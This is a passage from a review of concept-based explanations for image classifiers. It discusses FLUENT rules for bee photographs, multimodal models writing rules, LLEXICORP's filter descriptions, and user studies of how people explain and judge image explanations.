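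For the three ResNets, the rules identified the class much better than the classifier did. But FLUENT keeps the classifier's label, so for the older ResNet-50 it paired two-thirds of the labels with a rule for a different class. Such a rule can't explain the label, though the mismatch may warn the user that something is wrong.

On the bee photographs, agreement with the expected rule ranged from 43.8% to 98.2%. For every backbone, the group of the selected rule was less accurate than the classifier's label, by 1.5 to 21.8 percentage points. Each group has only one rule, so choosing the wrong rule means choosing the wrong group. With the fine-tuned ConvNeXt V2, the label and the selected rule belonged to different groups for 83 of the 600 photographs. A user might see the label "bumble bee" next to the rule for hairy leg bees. Allowing only rules for the predicted group would prevent this,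 but the label alone would then determine the rule.

The confidence scores don't reliably indicate such errors. For the same ConvNeXt V2, the average confidence was 0.967, but the rule was right only 85.8% of the time. Mirhaji and colleagues suggest that the concept predictors did worse on field photographs than on the selected examples used to measure their error rates, because features in field photographs are often hidden or hard to see from a given angle.

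They also acknowledge problems with the bee data. All 600 test photographs were among the 8,125 images they used to estimate the classifier's error rates, and 447 of the test photographs seem to come from the same observation of an insect as a training photograph. Performance on new bees could therefore be worse.

No one checked which concepts are visible in each photograph, either. Every green metallic sweat bee counts as having pollen on its hind legs, even if the photograph shows none. A system could therefore get a perfect score without finding the features it names, as with the species-level labels in CUB.

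### What such an explanation is good for

The selected rule does not reconstruct the classifier's reasoning, as Mirhaji and colleagues stress, because the formula uses only the classifier's label and error rates. One classifier might recognise sweat bees by their colour and another by the flowers they visit. If both give the same label and have the same error rates, FLUENT will produce the same explanation for both, as long as the concept predictors stay the same. FLUENT is therefore unsuitable for finding out whether a classifier relies on the background.

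It could still be useful to an amateur who helps to survey pollinators. The amateur probably wants to know how to recognise the bee next time, not how the network did it. The rule lists features the amateur can look for in the photograph, while a network's internal features might not help with this at all. If the photograph plainly shows dense hair on the hind legs and the label is "bumble bee", the amateur has reason to doubt the label without knowing anything about the classifier.

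For this purpose, the explanation needs to be true of the bee and easy to learn from. Mirhaji and colleagues haven't tested whether people learn from it, but they propose a user study that compares it with heatmaps, free text and no explanation. The wording on the screen would also matter, because FLUENT can support a fact about bees, such as "Sweat bees have a green head and no fuzz", but not a claim about the classifier, such as "the system chose this label because of the green head".

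### Asking multimodal models for rules

Expert rules exist only for some subjects, and someone has to convert them into logic. A multimodal model, a language model that also accepts images, can classify a picture and write a rule for it in the same answer. *Explaining is Harder Than Predicting Alone* (Quiles-Ramírez, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2026) tests how well this works and whether writing the rule affects the classification.

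Each prompt contained one or five labelled example images for each of two to four classes, and a new image to classify. The images came from four standard datasets of flowers, pets, textures and everyday objects. The researchers asked for the answer in five ways:

- The label alone.
- A short explanation in ordinary language.
- A minimal list of visible features.
- A list of features, if-then rules for all the classes, and a check of which rule applies.
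- Axioms in description logic, which Dalal and colleagues used to label neurons.

For the last format, an answer about a bee might contain the definition

SweatBee ≡ hasVisualFeature(green head) ⊓ hasVisualFeature(smooth body)

followed by the statements that the new image has both features, and then by the definition that applies. The definition covers only the classes and examples in the prompt, so "smooth body" might separate two bees here without being true of sweat bees in general.

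| Requested answer | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemma 4 26B | Qwen3 VL 8B | Llama 4 Scout | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 96.9% | 94.4% | 95.1% | 88.5% | 93.8% |
| Free text | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.7% | 90.3% | 93.6% |
| Features | 96.9% | 93.1% | 93.8% | 88.5% | 93.1% |
| If-then rules | 95.8% | 94.4% | 92.4% | 86.5% | 92.3% |
| Axioms | 96.2% | 92.4% | 83.0% | 88.9% | 90.1% |

Average accuracy falls as the explanations become more formal, and Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues conclude that deciding and explaining together is harder than only deciding. But most of the drop comes from Qwen, the smallest model. Without it, the average falls only from 93.3% to 92.5%. Gemini was slightly more accurate with free text than without an explanation, and Llama was slightly more accurate with axioms than with the label alone. Explaining may therefore reduce the accuracy of stronger models only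 slightly.

To assess the explanations, the researchers had another model, GPT-5 mini, score them from 1 to 5 on nine criteria. These are the average scores for four of them:

| Explanation | Mentions what matters in the image | No invented features | Distinguishes the class | Logically coherent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | 3.6 | 4.5 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Features | 3.6 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 4.9 |
| If-then rules | 3.7 | 4.8 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
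| Axioms | 2.3 | 4.4 | 3.1 | 3.0 |

The if-then rules did well and were the best at distinguishing the class from the alternatives. The axioms, which are meant to make the logic explicit, did much worse. Qwen's axioms scored only 1.1 out of 5 for specific detail, which suggests that they hardly described the images. The prompt's template used placeholders such as "F1" for the features, and Qwen may have copied these instead of filling them in. If so, its low score is due more to trouble with the format than to an inability to reason about features.

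Three researchers checked the judge by scoring 192 of the explanations themselves, with two people scoring each one. The rank correlation between their scores and the judge's was 0.66 for distinguishing the class, 0.62 for coherence, and only 0.38 for the absence of invented features. The last figure is low partly because most explanations scored close to 5, which leaves little variation to rank. Still, the high scores for the absence of invented features are among the least certain.

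Explanations that distinguished the class better tended to accompany correct labels, with a correlation of about 0.3 for most formats. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues suggest that models classify correctly when they find the distinguishing features. The judge could also have caused some of the correlation. It was told to ignore whether the label was correct, but it received the image, and features that support a wrong label are hard to find.

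None of these scores measures faithfulness. The prompt asks for the explanation before the label, so the rule could influence the decision, but the model could also recognise a beagle immediately and then write a suitable rule. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues cite earlier findings that language models' answers often don't depend on their written reasoning. One could test whether the label depends on the rule by changing a condition so that the rule points to another class, then letting the model continue to the label. If the label stayed the same, the model probably wasn't using the rule.

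In description logic, a program called a reasoner can check whether the label follows from the axioms. Quiles-Ramírez and colleagues leave this check to future work. It would catch errors in the logic, but the claim that the bee's head is green would still come from the model's own description of the image.

### Describing the filters inside a network

A language model can also describe evidence that another method has found inside a classifier. *LLEXICORP* (Kůr, Bajger and colleagues, 2025) combines GPT-4o with concept relevance propagation, which traces a class score back through individual filters, much as CoReX does. According to *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (2022), heatmaps for single filters don't fully reveal what each filter encodes. The method therefore also collects the images in which a filter contributed most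 to the prediction. These can differ from the images that activate the filter most, because a filter can be very active without affecting the class score.

LLEXICORP takes the five most relevant filters for a photograph and proceeds in three steps:

1. GPT-4o receives example images for each filter, with the relevant areas highlighted, and names the pattern they have in common.
2. It compares this name with the area that the filter highlights in the original photograph, and describes how the two relate to each other and to the predicted class.
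3. It combines the five descriptions into a summary, without receiving the images again.

In the second step, GPT-4o chooses from a fixed list of relations between the highlighted area and the named pattern. The area may show the pattern itself, share some visual features with it, show something that often occurs with it, or be unrelated to it. A similar list covers the relation to the class, such as being part of the object or part of its usual surroundings.

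For a photograph that the network VGG16 classified as an American chameleon, the summary lists five filters, labelled "lizards" (40.62%), "elongated shapes with distinct edges" (21.35%), "elongated green leaves or stems" (21.29%), "rough, scaly texture" (8.60%) and "circular holes or openings" (8.14%). The last filter responded to the lizard's eye. The leaves suggest that the network partly relied on the background. The percentages add up to 100, so they appear to be shares of the five filters' combined relevance, not of the whole prediction. VGG16 has hundreds of other filters in the same layer, and the summary doesn't show how much they contributed.

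This explanation is more closely tied to the classifier than FLUENT's, because the network determines which filters appear in it and how relevant they are. Its weak point is GPT-4o's interpretation of those filters. For a photograph of a cheeseburger, one filter highlighted the French fries, and the filter's example images showed wooden sticks and matches lying in parallel. GPT-4o explained that fries have a similar shape and often accompany cheeseburgers, so they reinforce the network's prediction.

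That may be right, but GPT-4o was given the predicted class and asked to relate the filter to it. A language model can find a link between almost any two things, and letting it declare a filter unrelated only helps if it does so when it should. Testing it with filters from a different photograph, or with a deliberately wrong class, would show how often it invents a connection.

Kůr and colleagues instead asked 21 volunteers to rate the explanations for eight photographs. The table shows how many agreed with each statement:

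| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The name describes a pattern common to the example images | 78% |
| The description identifies the highlighted area of the photograph | 61% |
| The explanation of the concept's presence is reasonable | 67% |
| It is useful for understanding the prediction | 65% |
| The summary adds nothing to the individual descriptions | 83% |
| The summary is helpful for understanding the prediction | 75% |
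| The summary is more helpful than the individual descriptions | 33% |

Respondents rated the explanation of the most relevant filter as useful in 92% of their answers, compared with 56% to 58% for the other four filters. A shorter explanation might therefore be almost as useful to readers, although leaving out the lizard's third filter would hide the network's reliance on leaves.

Kůr and colleagues consider the results promising for building users' trust. But the volunteers rated how convincing the explanations were, and could not check, for example, whether VGG16 would still recognise the cheeseburger without the fries.

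## What people say when they explain an image, and how they use concept explanations

The volunteers who judged LLEXICORP's explanation of the cheeseburger already had their own ideas about what counts as a reason. Philosophers and psychologists have studied such ideas for decades, and in 2019 the computer scientist Tim Miller reviewed their work for explainable AI researchers.

### Contrast, selection and the listener

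Miller found that when people ask why something happened, they usually want to know why it happened rather than something else, even if they leave the alternative unsaid. Suppose a classifier labels a photograph "bedroom". If someone wonders why it isn't a living room, "because there is a bed" is a good answer. If they wonder why it isn't a hospital ward, the bed doesn't answer the question, and the patterned curtains might be a better explanation.

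People also mention only a few of an event's many causes, and they tend to pick the unusual ones. Schuessler and Weiß (2019), drawing on Miller, note in *Minimalistic Explanations* that a full explanation of a complex model is often neither feasible nor understandable, so the explainer has to choose what to include. Explaining is also a social act, in which speakers leave out what their listeners already know. People rarely find statistics satisfying without a causal explanation.

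The methods in the earlier sections have these features to varying degrees. CoReX explains teapots by contrasting them with vases, which is close to how people explain things in everyday life. The contrastive sets of Canizales and colleagues list what to erase to change the label from "ship" to any other label, so they don't explain why the label wasn't "car".

All the methods choose what to include by a numerical score, not by what is unusual. Most sets in Vasu and colleagues' formula for bedrooms include a wall, because the classifier often needed it. A person would be unlikely to mention the wall, since every room has one. Leaving it out would make the explanation more natural but less faithful. Some methods also produce far too much for a human reader. Ramaswamy and colleagues' participants mostly preferred lists of 16 concepts or fewer, while Canizales and colleagues' method can return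 thousands of sets for one image.

Few of the methods take the user into account. GLARE answers users' questions and CoReX lets them exclude a concept, but neither keeps track of what a user already knows. FLUENT imitates an entomologist teaching a novice, but it gives experts the same explanation.

### What people mention when they compare pictures

In *Explaining Classifiers by Constructing Familiar Concepts*, Schneider and Vlachos (2022) collected people's descriptions of pictures while testing a method called ClaDec. ClaDec trains a decoder network to turn the activations of one layer of a classifier back into a picture. The decoder blurs details that the classifier has discarded or replaces them with something typical of the class.

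The researchers recruited 59 people online, 49 of whom did not know what deep learning was. Each person compared five small greyscale photographs of clothing with ClaDec's reconstructions and described in their own words what the AI had kept or changed. Of the 295 answers, 66% mentioned the overall shape, 40% a specific feature, 29% colour or grey tone, 24% pattern or texture, and 15% a logo or brand name.

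These figures don't show that people rely on shape more than on colour when they recognise clothing. The pictures were in greyscale. The instructions named "overall shape", "texture" and "grey tone" as things to look for, which Schneider and Vlachos acknowledge may have influenced the answers. The participants were also describing how two pictures differed, not why a picture showed a shirt, and they mostly mentioned shape to say that it had stayed the same.

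The answers fit Miller's point about contrast. About 15% mentioned only differences, although the instructions asked for similarities too. One participant wrote that the AI had erased the pattern and the zip, "so this image is no longer a sweater but a shirt". The answer includes a class, an alternative and the missing parts. A heatmap can't express this, and neither can Vasu and colleagues' formulas, which contain no negation.

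The reconstructions also provide some evidence about the classifier. The reconstructed handbags had a typical handbag shape but lacked their individual grey tones, which suggests that the classifier had discarded the tones. Fine textures were missing too, but the decoder may have caused that loss, because a comparison network trained only to copy the photographs also lost them.

### Recognising things from one cue

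Ge, Xiao and colleagues (2022), the group that developed the concept-graph method VRX, tested recognition more directly in *Contributions of Shape, Texture, and Color in Visual Recognition*. They reduced photographs to a single cue in three ways. The shape picture is a depth map of the object, without colour or surface pattern. The texture picture joins four greyscale patches cut from the object. The colour picture scrambles the object to remove its outlines while keeping its colours.

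The researchers picked 12 ImageNet classes that seemed to depend mainly on shape, 14 on texture, and 17 on colour. In each of 3,270 trials, one of 109 participants saw a reduced picture with two ordinary photographs of every class in the group, and chose the class the reduced picture belonged to. For comparison, the researchers trained separate networks on each type of reduced picture. The table gives the share of correct answers, with people first and networks second.

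| Classes chosen for | Shape only | Texture only | Colour only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 90%, 90% | 49%, 84% | 17%, 71% |
| Texture | 33%, 64% | 40%, 81% | 11%, 65% |
| Colour | 32%, 70% | 20%, 73% | 47%, 82% |

Ge and colleagues conclude that people and networks performed similarly. The same cue worked best for both in every row, but the researchers had chosen the classes to produce this pattern. For the classes chosen for texture or colour, shape was the second-best cue for people but narrowly the worst for the networks.

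The gap between people and the network is largest in the last column. Given only scrambled colours, people identified 17% of the objects in the first row and the network identified 71%, while guessing would give 8%. Practice explains some of this gap, because the networks had trained on hundreds of pictures per class and the participants had not. Still, the colours evidently contain a lot of information that people can't easily use.

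Each network received only one cue, so these results show which cues are informative, but not which ones an ordinary classifier relies on. Which cue matters most also depends on the classes. In a separate analysis, Ge and colleagues found that colour contributed most to telling apart the birds in CUB, which have similar shapes. In a dataset of vehicles, shape mattered most for boats and colour for military vehicles, which were always green.

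### Texture and shape in ordinary networks

In 2018, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested whether ordinary networks rely more on shape or texture by using pictures in which the two conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. Of the answers that matched either the shape or the texture, about 96% matched the shape for people, compared with only about 22% for ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The network would therefore usually have labeled the example "elephant".

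This result became well known as texture bias. It fits Ghorbani and colleagues' finding that a network could recognise some classes from parts scattered at random. But Doshi and colleagues pointed out in 2025 that the measure sets shape against texture, so a network can improve its shape score by getting worse at recognising textures. The measure also can't show that a network is good at both.

Doshi and colleagues therefore measured shape recognition separately with their rearranged patches, and models with similar ImageNet accuracy scored very differently. Also in 2025, Tom Burgert and colleagues suppressed one cue at a time instead of making cues conflict. They concluded that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet rely mostly on local shapes, not texture. Such networks might still be poor at recognising the whole shape, since a network could recognise a beak's outline without checking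 where the beak is.

So we can no longer safely assume that a classifier relies more on texture than on shape, or that it recognises shapes as people do. This matters for formulas like Vasu and colleagues', which name only objects and surfaces. If the classifier responds to the blanket's texture but the formula names the bed, people will probably accept the formula because they would have named the bed too.

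### The regions people point to

Schuessler and Weiß compared people with the network Inception v3 in a pilot study. They photographed seven everyday objects and asked four volunteers to name each object and mark the regions without which it would be much harder to identify. For the network, they used the heatmap method LIME, which hides random combinations of regions. They printed the regions that supported each label, cut them out and showed them to 20 researchers from various disciplines, 15 of whom returned the questionnaire.

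Participants identified the object 76% of the time when a cut-out explained a correct label, but only 19% of the time when it explained a wrong one. A few regions can therefore be enough for people, as well as networks, to identify an object. Schuessler and Weiß report only significant results, which do not include a difference in recognition between the volunteers' cut-outs and LIME's.

The cut-outs nevertheless looked different. Participants could tell which ones came from LIME 57% of the time when they saw one alone, and 83% of the time when they saw both versions next to the original photograph. Some commented that people had focused on the overall shape and on how regions occur together, while the algorithm had focused on patterns within smaller regions.

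The volunteers who marked the regions often circled several that overlapped or touched, because the combination or arrangement mattered to them. One volunteer mistook a bottle opener for a key and circled almost the whole object. A set of regions can't represent this reason, though a rule with spatial relations could.

Participants also trusted the volunteers' cut-outs more than LIME's, even though they were instructed to assume that an algorithm had produced every cut-out. The volunteers' cut-outs had an average rating of 3.83 out of 5, 28% higher than the 2.99 for LIME's. The abstract gives the difference as 79%, but that figure matches the gap between correct and wrong labels (3.89 against 2.17), so the two comparisons seem to have been mixed up.

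### Choosing between lists of concepts

Concept induction, which Dalal and colleagues used to label neurons, had already been through a larger test with people. In *Towards Human-Compatible XAI*, Widmer, Sarker and colleagues (2022) put together 45 pairs of photo sets, such as eight bedrooms and eight parks. For each pair, they made three lists of up to seven concepts that should apply to the first set but not to the second. One list came from concept induction and one from three human raters. For the third, "semi-random" list, they mixed up the photographs before running concept induction, so its concepts were present in the pictures but didn't separate the two sets.

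In each trial, a participant saw two of the lists and chose the one they considered more accurate. The 296 people in the analysis chose the concept induction list over the semi-random list 87% of the time, and the human list over the concept induction list 87% of the time. They chose the human list over the semi-random one 97% of the time.

Results for some pairs differed greatly from the averages. For poolrooms and driveways, participants preferred concept induction to the human list by 75 votes to 23. For valleys and yards, they preferred the semi-random list to concept induction by 74 to 24. They preferred the semi-random list in four of the 45 pairs, and a user can't know in advance whether the list they get will be a good one.

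No classifier had sorted these photographs, so the experiment tests how well the lists describe a difference between pictures. A second experiment, with 100 participants, used a simple classifier that predicted the type of scene from a list of object tags, not from the image itself. Participants saw a group of photographs that it had classified correctly, such as kitchens, and a group that it had classified incorrectly, such as other rooms labelled as kitchens. They then decided which group a list of concepts described.

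Widmer and colleagues measured performance with d′, which is 0 when someone guesses. At a d′ of 2, someone with no preference for either answer would be right about 84% of the time. Concept induction led to values between 1.7 and 2.1, and human lists to values between 3.1 and 15.3. The human lists were clearly better, although the highest values shouldn't be taken literally, because a d′ of 4 already means almost no mistakes.

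The researchers conclude that concept induction could help analysts detect misclassified images. However, the photographs in their study were already in groups, so participants didn't have to detect any misclassified ones, which made their task easier than that of an analyst with unsorted photographs.

### Danger on the railway

Object names are of limited use for explaining an abstract class such as danger. A person on a railway track is in danger whether walking or standing, so a danger classifier should treat both cases alike. Müller (2025), in *When concept-based XAI is imprecise*, tested whether people appreciate this kind of generalisation.

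Her 33 participants each saw 60 photographs of people near railway tracks, each with a verdict of "dangerous" or "not dangerous" presented as an AI's. A heatmap marked the person, and five snippets from other photographs showed the concept the AI had supposedly recognised. Müller had prepared all the verdicts and explanations by hand, without a real AI. Participants rated from 0 to 100 how well the AI had done its job. The examples in the table are for a photograph of someone walking on the tracks, but the ratings are averages over all photographs.

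| Type of concept | Example of what the snippets show | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Precise | people walking on the tracks | 62.8 |
| Generalising | people on the tracks, with varying actions | 54.8 |
| Wrong action | people standing on the tracks | 56.6 |
| Wrong relation | people walking in various places | 39.9 |
| Irrelevant | people in blue jeans | 31.9 |

Müller expected the generalising concepts to do as well as the precise ones and better than those with the wrong action, but neither prediction held. Participants noticed when the relation to the tracks was wrong, but they gave no credit for sensible generalisation. Some complained that the snippets were too different from each other or from the photograph, and no one complained that they were too precise. Participants may have thought the AI's job was to find the most similar pictures. Müller suggests that adding a phrase such as "being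 on tracks" might help people recognise what the snippets have in common, which supports naming concepts in words.

The ratings also depended heavily on whether participants agreed with the verdict. When the AI answered "dangerous", precise concepts got an average of 91 from participants who agreed and 41 from those who disagreed. Even irrelevant concepts got 44 when participants agreed. The question was about the AI's overall performance, so it was reasonable for participants to consider the verdict, but ratings like these can't measure the quality of an explanation alone.

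Participants also gave each concept a short label, mentioning the relation to the tracks in 77% of labels and the action in 39%. In earlier studies, people asked to describe or label pictures seldom mentioned where things were. Almost everyone did in this study, because location determined the danger. What people say about an image evidently depends on what they need to know, so figures such as the 66% for shape in the clothing study may not apply to other tasks. It can also depend on experience. Müller's participants were novices, whereas train drivers pay close attention to people's actions and body language.

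### Using explanations of bird photographs

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) reports a pilot study, also with 33 participants, that included a test with right and wrong answers to measure what people can do, which ratings of what they like don't show. The paper introduces IsoPartFormer, a classifier that divides a bird into six unnamed parts and processes each one separately, so that evidence attributed to the wing can't come from the head. In other transformers, self-attention mixes information from different parts. When the researchers replaced a part with a plain colour, existing part-based classifiers still attributed most of the original evidence to it.

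They also checked whether the importance an explanation assigns to each part predicts the effect of removing that part. The rank correlation was 0.94 for IsoPartFormer and at most 0.34 for the other methods. The pilot is therefore a rare chance to see whether more faithful explanations are also more useful.

In one task, participants saw a photograph with four explanations, each for a different species, and picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. The species' names were hidden. The researchers also counted how often their choices matched the classifier's prediction. In the other task, participants saw one explanation and judged whether the classifier's prediction, which they couldn't see, was correct.

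| Explanation | True species picked | Classifier's choice picked | Correctness judged rightly |
|---|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer (parts with percentages) | 43.4% | 51.5% | 53.4% |
| Grad-CAM (heatmap) | 40.4% | 38.4% | 64.6% |
| ProtoViT (matching regions in other images) | 39.4% | 46.5% | 54.7% |
| PDiscoFormer (heatmap of parts) | 25.3% | 33.3% | 50.8% |
| Guessing | 25% | 25% | 50% |

IsoPartFormer did best in the first two columns, but its lead over Grad-CAM in picking the true species could easily be due to chance (p = 0.81). Only the difference from PDiscoFormer was significant (p = 0.02), and the researchers did not correct for multiple comparisons. They suggest that faithful explanations make a classifier's decisions easier to anticipate, but they base this on the second column, for which they report no significance test. Each type of explanation also came from a different classifier,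 so some of the differences may be due to the classifiers rather than the explanations.

In the last column, the ordinary heatmap did best. It was the only type of explanation whose 95% interval, from 56% to 73%, excluded the accuracy expected from guessing. With PDiscoFormer, participants judged 77% of the predictions to be correct, although only about half were. Tomczyk and colleagues are running a larger study.

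Larger studies of visual explanations have also had disappointing results. The tasks in the pilot come from HIVE, a framework that Sunnie Kim and colleagues introduced in 2022 and tested with nearly 1,000 people. They found that explanations led people to trust predictions, even wrong ones, and did not help them tell correct predictions from incorrect ones. In his doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability*, Thomas Fel found that heatmaps helped people spot biases in simple cases but were of little use in complex ones. These results don't cover rules made of named concepts, which might do better or worse. Tomczyk and colleagues cite an estimate that fewer than 1% of papers on explainable AI test their explanations with people.

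### Whether explanations should match human practice

Fel considers two possible reasons why heatmaps fail. Classifiers may not reason enough like people, which suggests changing the classifier. Or heatmaps may reveal too little of what classifiers perceive, which suggests better explanations of whatever the classifier does, however strange. Researchers who study concepts disagree in a similar way.

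Those who want explanations to resemble the ones people give can argue that an accurate explanation is useless if no one understands it. Schuessler and Weiß's participants accepted that one decision could have several reasonable explanations, but they expected each to match their intuition. Müller recommends that designers draw on findings from cognitive science about how people categorise and generalise.

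The main objection is that a classifier may use cues that no person would name. Ge and colleagues' network, for example, could recognise vehicles by their mixture of colours. If a classifier did this, the accurate reason would be hard to put into words and would sound odd. An explanation that mentioned wheels and windows instead would satisfy most readers but hide the real cue.

Adapting explanations to people's habits can accidentally make them less faithful to the model. Before their second experiment, Widmer and colleagues removed abstract concepts from the program's lists because the human raters had mostly named specific objects. This does no harm if a list only has to describe photographs, but in an explanation of a neural network, the same filter could remove the concept that the network depends on.

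Fel also trained networks to imitate human explanations as well as to give the right labels. Their strategies became more like human ones, and their accuracy improved. For such a network, an explanation that sounds natural is more likely to be true. But like NeSyFOLD's retraining, this method changes the classifier, so it doesn't explain an existing one.

A method can answer the question a person asked, in familiar words, without misrepresenting the classifier. Including only some of the reasons is harder to reconcile with faithfulness, because leaving the wall out of the bedroom rule changes the rule's meaning. As a compromise, a method could give the short answer first and let the reader ask for the rest.

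User ratings are a poor guide for choosing a method. Müller's participants gave higher ratings when they agreed with the classifier's verdict and when the snippets closely matched the photograph. A developer who relied on these ratings would tend to favour explanations that confirm what people already think.
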